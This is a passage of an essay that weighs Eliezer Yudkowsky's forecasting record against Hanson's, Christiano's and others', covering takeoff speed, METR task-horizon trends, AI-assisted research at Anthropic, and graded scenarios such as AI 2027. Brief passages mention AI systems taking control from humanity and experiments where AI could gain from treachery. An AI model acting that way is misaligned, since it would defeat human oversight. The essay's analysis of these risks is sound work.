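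In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Shah described a second argument that he has more sympathy for, though much less than Yudkowsky appears to have. The argument is that people build AI systems to get things done, and such systems may well work by combining beliefs about the world with separate goals. If the goals are bad, a capable system will seek power to pursue them. Shah thought most listeners would take the first argument from the 2016 talk, and similar rhetoric had once misled him. But he also thought Yudkowsky might have meant the second and compressed it too much. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours looking into this, did not think Yudkowsky or his colleagues had ever argued for the mistaken version. Garfinkel later agreed that he should add caveats to the example or drop it. It seems best to drop it, since nobody has established which argument Yudkowsky was making.

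Another commenter gave a further example of overconfidence, from physics. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, was obviously correct. The commenter thought it might well be correct but that Yudkowsky was too certain of it. A former physicist replied that if many-worlds is true, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for being so sure.

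The log score shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports 99.9 percent and Yudkowsky believes 99.99999 percent, figures the commenter made up for illustration. The extra confidence raises his score by about a thousandth of a bit if many-worlds is true and lowers it by 13 bits if it is false. Extreme overconfidence is therefore almost invisible in a forecaster's record until one of those forecasts proves wrong. No experiment has settled whether many-worlds is true, and Christiano, who largely shares Yudkowsky's opinion of it, said the issue did not look to him like a question of track record at all.

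### Whether Yudkowsky admitted the mistakes

Finally, Garfinkel charged that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his early failures into account and wrote as if he thought highly of his own forecasting. Bensinger pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays from 2008 in which Yudkowsky examines his own errors, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel knew of these essays, but remembered them as mainly explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI and why his plan to build AGI had ignored the problem. He was looking for a passage in which Yudkowsky says that he spent years fearing nanotechnology, was wrong, and now forecasts AI differently as a result.

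Habryka pointed to a more recent essay in which Yudkowsky discusses his early predictions of when AI and nanotechnology would arrive. Habryka reads it as an admission that he was badly wrong, partly because he knew nothing then about cognitive biases or about spreading probability over a range of dates. Yudkowsky has also mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. The charge that he never acknowledged the failures is therefore too strong. But nobody in the discussion cited a passage in which he lowers his confidence about AI catastrophe because he was once so confident about nanotechnology.

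Commenters disagreed about how much credit someone should get for admitting a mistake. One said that disowning an old opinion doesn't erase the bad prediction from a person's record. Habryka answered that people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. These points are compatible, because the first is about scoring past predictions and the second is about whether to trust someone in future. The best evidence of learning would be a run of better forecasts. Yudkowsky, however, calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and says that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse. This reluctance protects him from repeating his mistake of 2001, but it also makes it hard for others to tell whether he has improved.

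### What Garfinkel would change

After reading the replies, Garfinkel posted long reflections on what he had got right and wrong. He said he should have either defended or dropped his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. He had given two reasons to trust Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the first arguments. Garfinkel had set these against a list of mistakes and declared that the two sides at least balanced, without showing how he weighed them. He agreed that this left his main conclusion poorly supported.

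He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He first meant to argue this, but when he realised he couldn't prove it, he kept the examples that had come to mind and labelled them cherry-picked. Habryka replied that the only two clear failures come from the same early period. The 2005 plan for a small team extends that period by a few years, but Habryka seems right that the evidence does not cover Yudkowsky's whole career.

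Garfinkel still thinks that the record shows a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. Bensinger disputed most of the examples but agreed with him about public discussion.

### Why cautious people have clean records

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected less to the examples than to what Garfinkel inferred from them. He considers Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He argued that when other researchers can't be critiqued in the same way, it is mostly because they never made big claims, often because they lacked the early insights. In his view, anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record.

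Ngo also worried about the incentives. Some people publish the conclusions they reach themselves, while others first adjust their views towards everyone else's. The second group will look better calibrated. But if readers defer only to that group, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and those who supply the original ideas lose all influence.

Garfinkel replied that Ngo was mixing up two questions, whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He did not dispute that Yudkowsky is innovative, but argued that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have got there early by being too easily convinced. Another commenter argued that, with AI risk in particular, someone biased towards expecting doom will spend more time looking for dangers and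 so is more likely to find a real one. Yudkowsky's early warning is therefore weak evidence against the bias that Garfinkel suspects.

The same record can count for or against a forecaster, depending on the probabilities they gave. Suppose a bold forecaster makes ten unusual and independent predictions, each of which a cautious colleague would give a 2 percent chance, and three come true. A critic could list seven embarrassing failures, while the colleague, who published nothing, would have none. If the bold forecaster gave each prediction 30 percent, each success gains 3.9 bits on the colleague and each failure loses 0.5, for a total gain of about 8 bits, or roughly 300 to 1 in the bold forecaster's favour. If the bold forecaster instead gave each prediction 90 percent, the same results produce a loss of 6.6 bits, or about 95 to 1 in the colleague's favour.

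Ngo is therefore right that a list of failures is unfair to people who say a lot, and Garfinkel is right that originality does not excuse overconfidence. To weigh these points in Yudkowsky's case, a reader would need his probabilities and a complete list of his predictions, and neither exists. One admirer compared him to the physicist Leo Szilard, who expected Germany to win the Second World War but foresaw the atomic bomb years before others did. This admirer would move towards Yudkowsky's view and think "we're probably doomed", but would not adopt his 99 percent confidence.

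### Two ways to defer

Ngo and Shah both consider Yudkowsky overconfident, but they disagree about how readers should respond. Shah defends Garfinkel's approach of judging how reasonable and accurate people's stated beliefs have been and giving less weight to those who do badly. Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence, then give the corrected worldview a large share of the weight. He thinks coherent worldviews are rare and help mainly by showing which considerations matter. Shah doubts that coherence helps decide whose views deserve more weight, because most people considered experts already have a coherent view of their subject.

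Ngo also warns against borrowing beliefs one at a time. A donor might adopt Yudkowsky's belief that AI matters more than any other cause but ignore his belief that extra money can do little to make AI safe. The donor would then follow a plan that neither Yudkowsky nor his critics would recommend.

To show that the exact weight matters less than people think, Ngo considered a hypothetical organisation devoted to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems. He assumed that its value depends on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. Yudkowsky might put that at 90 percent, while Ngo puts it at 10, so choosing between them wholesale changes the organisation's value by a factor of nine. But Ngo thinks the realistic choice is a different one. A reader who pays Yudkowsky no special attention would use Ngo's 0.1. A reader who assumes that Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two and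 gives the corrected figure 30 percent of the weight would get

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation is then worth about twice as much. Ngo considers a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such a grant.

Shah answered with cases in which the gap is far larger. Besides the pandemic example, where Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom makes the work look almost worthless, Shah imagined giving a newcomer a typical set of alignment papers. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see less than a 1 percent chance of this helping the newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would put the chance above 50 percent. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would expect to reduce the risk of extinction by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and would expect the rest of the field to reduce it by no more than 0.01. On those figures,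 helping Yudkowsky is a thousand times as valuable as all other alignment work. Shah thought it 10 to 100 times less valuable, so the two would differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, and Shah acknowledged that his numbers were second-hand.

Ngo and Shah got such different answers because Ngo changed only the probability that Yudkowsky is right, while Shah also changed how much good an action would do if he is. Shah thought Ngo's method was absurd as a general way to compare charities. If one person is 70 percent sure that the supporters of a deworming charity are right and another is 50 percent sure, nobody would conclude that their estimates of the charity's value can differ by at most a factor of 1.4.

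Averaging the two views, as in the mixture of experts, shows where each man has a point. Suppose preventing pandemics is worth 1 if humanity survives AI, and everyone except Yudkowsky gives survival a 50 percent chance. A reader who gives Yudkowsky 10 percent of the weight values the work at 0.45, and one who gives him 30 percent values it at 0.35. The ten-thousandfold drop occurs only if the reader adopts his view completely. But when Yudkowsky rates an action extremely highly, averaging lets his estimate determine the reader's choice even at a tiny weight. If he values the action at 1,000, everyone else values it at 0.1, and the best alternative is worth 1, the action wins once his weight passes about a tenth of one percent.

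Ngo proposes giving each worldview a share of the money, time or influence, to be spent on what matters most according to that worldview. Yudkowsky's worldview would then influence how promising new researchers are trained, without taking all the money from pandemic prevention. Shah replied that the important question is then how large the share should be. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent would double the number of newcomers who start out on Yudkowsky's approach.

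If a reader wants only a risk estimate, the two methods may give similar results. Suppose that Yudkowsky says 95 percent and nine other researchers say 5 percent. Giving all ten equal weight, as Garfinkel might, produces an estimate of 14 percent. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and giving it 30 percent of the weight, as in Ngo's example, produces 18 percent. With the same weight but no correction, the estimate is 32 percent. Shah thought Garfinkel was writing mainly for readers who take Yudkowsky's stated probabilities without correcting them.

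### After the book

The publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 brought Yudkowsky's old predictions back into the news. In the Guardian, Shariatmadari grouped the nanotechnology claim with other false alarms, such as Malthus's forecasts of overpopulation and the Y2K bug. He did not think this settled the matter, since a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

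In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book directly because they regard it as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They have a stake in the argument, since their critics say their own work on AI will destroy the world, and Barnett and Besiroglu are the two bettors who conceded early after GPT-4. Garfinkel objects that events have refuted some of Yudkowsky's predictions, while the three object that nothing could refute his current one. Both objections can be right, because Yudkowsky gave dates for his early predictions but makes his current one conditional.

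Soares came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky, so he has no failed predictions from the 1990s. A commenter under Garfinkel's post raised this in 2022, noting that Soares gives about the same risk estimate for much the same reasons. Another commenter replied that Soares adds little independent evidence, because nobody would become director of MIRI without agreeing with its central claims. Still, a reader who rejects the estimate only because of what Yudkowsky wrote at 20 has to explain why Soares reached it too.

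The best-supported failures in Yudkowsky's record are his dates for nanotechnology and transhuman AI. They are not fully independent, since both came from his belief as a young man that enormous technological change was close. A reader who gives equal weight to his 95 percent chance of catastrophe and an optimist's 5 percent starts at 50 percent. If the reader treats the two failures together as odds of 10 to 1 against Yudkowsky, which is the harsher reading of his 2001 forecast, that estimate falls to 13 percent. It falls only to 43 percent if there is a one in five chance that his timing errors are relevant to his judgement of catastrophe.

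## Predictions about how suddenly AI would advance

Yudkowsky's early predictions of when AI would arrive were wrong, but he could still be right about how it will arrive. On that question, he is best known for predicting that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly and in one place. He defended this view against Hanson in 2008 and Christiano in 2021. Both expected a broader and more gradual change.

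### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. An ebook by the two men and colleagues collects the posts, the live debate and some later summaries. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and transform the world, but neither claimed to know in which decade. They disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

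Yudkowsky predicted a sudden jump in one AI's abilities, over weeks or hours, which he called "FOOM". In the scenario he usually imagined, a small team finds a few deep insights and, in its basement, writes a program smart enough to improve its own code. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from superhuman AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He didn't expect hardware to be an obstacle, because he thought a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. When Hanson asked how big the jump might be, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

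He relied heavily on a comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to a better design, which he called architecture. No amount of experience lets a chimpanzee do science. If a fairly small change in design achieved so much, a small team might find another such change.

Hanson instead attributed the human advantage to language, which let people accumulate knowledge over a very long time. He thought a group with better brains but without that knowledge would lose to ordinary people supported by a civilisation. He expected AI to develop as aircraft did, through many small improvements from a large community. He also expected companies to trade tools and knowledge, and the whole economy to speed up together. He thought it slightly more likely than not that brain emulations (detailed scans of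 human brains, run on computers) would come before hand-programmed AI.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave probabilities for most of their predictions, so nobody can calculate log scores for them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, uses a looser test. For each topic, the reviewer asks which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

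### Computing power and data

People usually date the deep learning boom to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest. Its main techniques already existed. According to the reviewer, the most important factor was its makers' use of graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in leading training runs doubled about every six months, growing about 65,000-fold over sixteen doublings.

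Better algorithms also helped. One estimate in the comments is that they cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 over the same years, which is only about five and a half doublings of efficiency. In other estimates from the discussion, the contributions of algorithms and computing power are closer in size. Computing power was not a minor factor in any of these estimates, though Yudkowsky had expected it to be. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes those years well.

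One commenter defended Yudkowsky by imagining that researchers in 2008 were sent either today's chips or today's papers. The commenter thought the papers would help more, because the researchers could use 2008 chips to build a supercomputer and train a small language model within a year, whereas with only today's chips they would need many years to discover the methods. This may be right, but the researchers would still need a supercomputer, and Yudkowsky had said that a desktop would be enough.

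Yudkowsky has since said that AI depends on so much computing power because researchers aren't clever enough to manage with less. If he's right, that dependence isn't evidence against his claim that a human-level mind could run on an old desktop, which nobody has tested. But Hanson gave much more probability than Yudkowsky did to the way people have actually built AI. The untested claim could still matter later if AI systems begin to find the efficient algorithms that people missed.

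Predictions about data are harder to score, because different AI systems support different sides. In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days without seeing any human games, and it beat all the earlier versions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because the system had not needed the knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. He also pointed out that within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improving code.

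Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its progress. He claimed only that Hanson's view would have done worse. Hanson replied that simple tools had always beaten people at narrow tasks such as sorting lists, and that he had never claimed there were no more of them to find. He doubted that such tools would ever be enough for most of the work in an economy. AlphaGo Zero is therefore only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's.

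Language models are evidence for Hanson's view on data. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and choosing the right mixture takes substantial work. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for data, more than it lists for network design. The reviewer declined to name a winner because it was unclear whether language models or systems like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for future AI. Language models have mattered much more so far, so Hanson seems to have a modest lead on data.

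### One general method, and the CYC project

Yudkowsky's best claim to foresight is about how general AI methods would be. A single fairly simple kind of network can now translate, write code, answer legal questions and describe pictures. He has said that in 2008 he argued for general methods, while Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each subject. He has also said that GPT-3 turned out even simpler and more general than he had expected.

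Yudkowsky remembered telling Hanson that people design cars without a special brain region for car design, but the reviewer searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find quite that argument. The closest passage is a prediction that an AI able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs. An AI could have such broad abilities without being simple.

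Hanson's position is clearer. He once called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and a suitable mathematical design would be enough to produce an AI as intelligent as a person. In 2017 he still thought that a few simple general tools wouldn't suffice and that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. GPT-4 would have astonished someone who believed this. A participant in the 2017 discussion who leaned towards Hanson's view said in advance that he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complicated. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 fits this description well, since the design hardly changed while the network became much larger. Yudkowsky's record is therefore better here, even if he remembers his prediction as more precise than it was.

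The clearest result concerns Hanson's praise of CYC, a hand-built database. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and its staff write each fact in a logical notation, such as that a certain person is an engineer. The company now claims 25 million such statements. Hanson admired the database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. He thought this would leave it with a little arithmetic and logic but no knowledge of the world.

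No leading AI system needs CYC, and by 2011 Hanson had partly backed down, suggesting that CYC might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form. His mistake came from the same belief that helped him on data. He was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge, but wrong that people would have to write it down in a special format. Judging Hanson only on the first point, or Yudkowsky only on the second, would be too generous.

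AI is also well ahead of brain emulation, as Yudkowsky expected. But Hanson thought emulation was only slightly more likely to come first. If he gave emulation a 55 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 20 percent, their chances for AI would be 45 and 80 percent, so AI coming first would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.8 to 1.

### A small team or a whole industry

In 2008 AI researchers used so many different designs that Yudkowsky could hardly imagine two systems exchanging anything they had learned. He expected improvements to one AI to stay inside it, which would let a leader pull further ahead. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety and then settle on a standard form. AI did settle on one, a type of network called the transformer, which most leading systems now use. An improvement discovered by one company can therefore often help the others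 with speech, text and images.

Commenters disputed whether this sharing extends to what the systems have learned. One argued that companies train each new large language model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have guessed, and that averaging two networks works only if they shared the early part of their training. Others mentioned ways to connect a language model to a vision model, or to train one model on another's answers. Hanson was clearly right about the sharing of methods, but whether he was also right about learned knowledge depends on how much retraining still counts as sharing.

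Hanson also did better on the number of competitors. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that DeepMind had pulled ahead of its competitors in Go, contrary to Hanson's picture of a broad market. But in 2022 Christiano observed that many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches and that none had got far ahead of the basic formula. The leading developers employ hundreds of people, raise billions of dollars and sell their models to the public. This fits Hanson's picture much better than the expectation that a small team would build advanced AI in a basement.

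### Who came off better

The reviewer thinks Hanson did a little better overall, and that reasonable readers could conclude anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Garfinkel also sides with Hanson in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, because progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. He lists the topic among his "somewhat disputable" examples because nobody yet knows how the takeoff will go. In the comments, he agrees that Hanson was wrong about CYC and overestimated how many separate modules AI would need.

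Garfinkel mainly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. To justify predicting an abrupt jump in economic growth by many orders of magnitude, Yudkowsky offered the chimpanzee comparison and three other considerations: the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated beside a computer operating system, and natural selection produced human minds even though it is a simple process. Garfinkel considers these very weak support for such an extreme forecast. He later explained that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. This criticism would hold even if a fast takeoff happened.

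Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that he had done better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". Gwern was amazed that anyone could see the past decade as a strong vindication of Hanson, and noted that Hanson had hardly been claiming victory. Another person thought deep learning contradicted both men's models in different ways.

The most convincing verdict comes from a commenter under the review. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on how soon AI would come and how general its methods would be, while Hanson had one on the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. In each group, the commenter judged one man basically right and the other clearly very wrong. If a reader treats each group as 4 to 1 evidence for the man who was right, the two cancel. But Hanson's successes bear more directly on takeoff,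 because a small team can't easily get far ahead of everyone else if it first needs a vast data centre. That is a good reason to lean towards Hanson on how concentrated progress will be, but not to think it will be slow.

It is also a poor reason to expect humanity to survive. The reviewer reports that Hanson puts the chance of doom below 1 percent, but several commenters objected. One recalled him giving about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another pointed out that Hanson expects AI to replace humanity eventually and does not regard this as a disaster. He may not count as an optimist under the definition of a risk estimate used for everyone else here.

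### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, held mainly on the chat service Discord, involved less disagreement than the earlier debate because Christiano also expected AI to become extremely powerful and dangerous. Yudkowsky summarized his own view as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

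Christiano argued from economics that before anyone builds a very valuable AI, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is slightly less valuable, so revenue and investment should rise along the way. He did not find it strange for a company to spend $1 billion a year on research and then quickly start making $1 billion a year, but he thought it was crazy to suppose that someone would spend $1 billion and then make $100 billion a year, let alone spend $100 million and take over the world. He didn't consider Go a counterexample, because so few people had tried hard to build a good Go program that plenty of easy progress remained.

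Yudkowsky's side answered with the example of humans, who evolved from an unremarkable species into a dominant one without passing through many profitable stages. Christiano objected that companies, unlike natural selection, plan ahead and invest as soon as they can see a payoff.

Yudkowsky also objected that after every surprise, people find some quantity that had been rising smoothly all along, and that they will be able to find one when the world ends too. Such trends, he said, had not helped anyone predict AlphaGo. Christiano replied that this objection should itself produce predictions. If a gradualist lists ten trends in advance, the gradualist should think each more likely to continue than Yudkowsky does, and they could bet on all ten.

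He then said he expected Yudkowsky to forecast too many breaks in measurable trends, underestimate how far companies would continue to scale up AI, overestimate DeepMind's lead and predict AGI too soon. Investment did keep growing, and DeepMind did not stay ahead of everyone else. However, these were Christiano's guesses about what Yudkowsky believed, and Yudkowsky had not given figures of his own, so they can't count against his track record. On the one question where both gave figures, the Olympiad bet, progress was faster than Christiano had expected.

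Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly made a second bet, on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach their mark first. Revenue figures could settle this, but neither man gave a probability, so the result would show only which man's expectation was correct.

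### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

Christiano had already proposed a way to decide how gradual a takeoff was. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose growth in successive years is 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent, and then 100 percent. By the end of the fourth year output has grown by a factor of

1.05 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.50 = 2.35

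so the four-year doubling came first and Christiano wins. If growth is instead 3, 3, 5 and 10 percent before the year of 100 percent, output has grown by a factor of only 1.23 when the explosion starts, and he loses.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky doubts the prediction partly because governments make it hard to deploy new technology, especially while it is imperfect. He has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs a regulator's permission. If he is right, AI could improve quite gradually in the laboratory with almost no effect on economic output until the end.

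The test remains unsettled because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. Even if growth jumped to 19 percent a year in January 2027, the first four-year doubling would not finish until the end of 2030. Christiano's prediction includes no start date for the acceleration, and ordinary growth until then would not support either man's view. The same difficulty kept them from betting on growth.

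A settled result would also say little about whether to trust pessimists or optimists, as both men are pessimists.

### The shape of progress in 2025 and 2026

Other measures give earlier evidence than world output. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth in the best score therefore sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

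This is hard to score. Two years of steady progress fits what Christiano would predict, and he had accused Yudkowsky of expecting too many breaks in trends. But Yudkowsky insisted that he too extrapolates straight lines while they last. Neither Christiano, Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave a probability that a trend like this would nearly double its slope and then hold, so the index should barely change how much anyone trusts each of them.

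METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In a year, the length grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

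Growth has therefore accelerated, but over years and at several companies that all use enormous amounts of computing power, whereas Yudkowsky's FOOM was to take weeks or hours in one place. The speed is stronger evidence against capability sceptics than for either side of the takeoff debate. Neither side predicted how the length of tasks AI could complete would grow.

The evidence on AI research is more relevant, because Yudkowsky's argument was mostly about what happens when AI improves itself. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic is delegating more and more of its AI development to AI. Anthropic says that its model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and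 people still supervised the work.

In 2022, Christiano said that if a company's programmers used AI to become three times as productive, and the company also sold that AI to everyone else, he thought this would look more like Hanson's story than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own work and sells it to others, though it has not shown a threefold gain. Hanson and Christiano considered this long period of partial automation more likely than someone expecting a sudden start in a basement would have. It is the best evidence from these two years for the gradual side, but it is only moderate evidence because Yudkowsky never said that AI couldn't help with research before an intelligence explosion.

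In September 2026 Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. Both sides should therefore have expected no doubling at this stage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Whether the feedback will be strong enough

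When better AI speeds up AI research, the result can be a mild boost or an explosion, depending on how strong the effect is. Suppose AI's abilities now double in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, growth is fast but steady. If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, progress slows down. If each takes 20 percent less time, the doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and the total time for infinitely many of them is only

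4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

No real process could double forever, but abilities would rise enormously before some limit stopped them.

METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a paper in which nine economists, including two at METR, study models of this kind. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating. The most uncertain part of their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

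They consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last. Researchers could run short of data, computing power for training and running models, or capacity for experiments. AI might also become very good at research without improving much at anything else. Most of these are versions of Hanson's claim that progress needs many resources besides clever ideas. But METR does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and the two economists say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimates of the model's parameters are a very rough first draft, and they want AI companies to publish more data about how AI affects their research.

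Even with better data, it may become clear only late whether growth is steady or accelerating. In the example above, AI capability doubles three times in the first year under steady growth and four times under accelerating growth, making AI 8 or 16 times as capable as at the start. METR already considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, so it might be hard to tell the two cases apart until the accelerating one has only about eight months left.

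## Published forecasts graded afterwards, on both sides

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how AI would take off but seldom predicted what would happen in a particular year. A few other people who worry about AI have written year-by-year forecasts and later graded them or had readers grade them, but sceptics have seldom done so.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story has a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible version of each year he could think of, then took it as given when writing the next. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed with him how the predictions had turned out.

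Kokotajlo's story is most accurate about the order of technical advances. He expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work together in what he called bureaucracies. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger. This fairly describes today's reasoning models and the agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

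*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the sections on 2022 to 2024: 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader was an outsider, but spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario.

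Another grader might have reached a different total. The evaluation's list of the most impressive predictions includes the one that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Kokotajlo did worse on industry and politics. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although he says outsiders can't easily measure how much propaganda there is. His weaker record in these areas matters because a risk estimate depends on how companies and governments respond to AI as well as on what AI can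 do.

Kokotajlo's story contains few probabilities, and no optimist's forecast from 2021 has been graded the same way, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio. A capability sceptic would probably have missed the move from chatbots to agents, but an alignment optimist could have predicted it too. The passages about safety don't distinguish alignment optimists from pessimists either. Kokotajlo wrote that researchers would set up situations where an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would then argue about the confusing results. Collier says this certainly happened in 2025, but both sides could have expected the argument.

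When Collier asked how far the story's success should raise her trust in him, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that automate coding and then AI research during 2027. The systems become superintelligent and able to take control from humanity.

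In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario. It gave each measurable forecast a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65 and revised this upwards in July 2026.

| Measure | AI 2027's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
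| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combined their forecasts. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors averaged by category instead, because they think computing power is a weaker sign of how capable AI is becoming. They had a stake in the result, but this choice made their scenario look worse.

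They were less strict with themselves about the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. They report both figures, but someone grading a rival would probably use the published graph.

The authors also found that their initial estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was too high. After they published, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that their estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. Revenue, by contrast, has moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading, one of the authors said in a reply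 to an outside assessment on Second Thoughts.

The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but some were vague or easy to get right. They admitted that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published. They also gave themselves credit for predicting that companies would update models "frequently". A commenter took this to mean every day or week, and thought the prediction deserved a B or B-minus.

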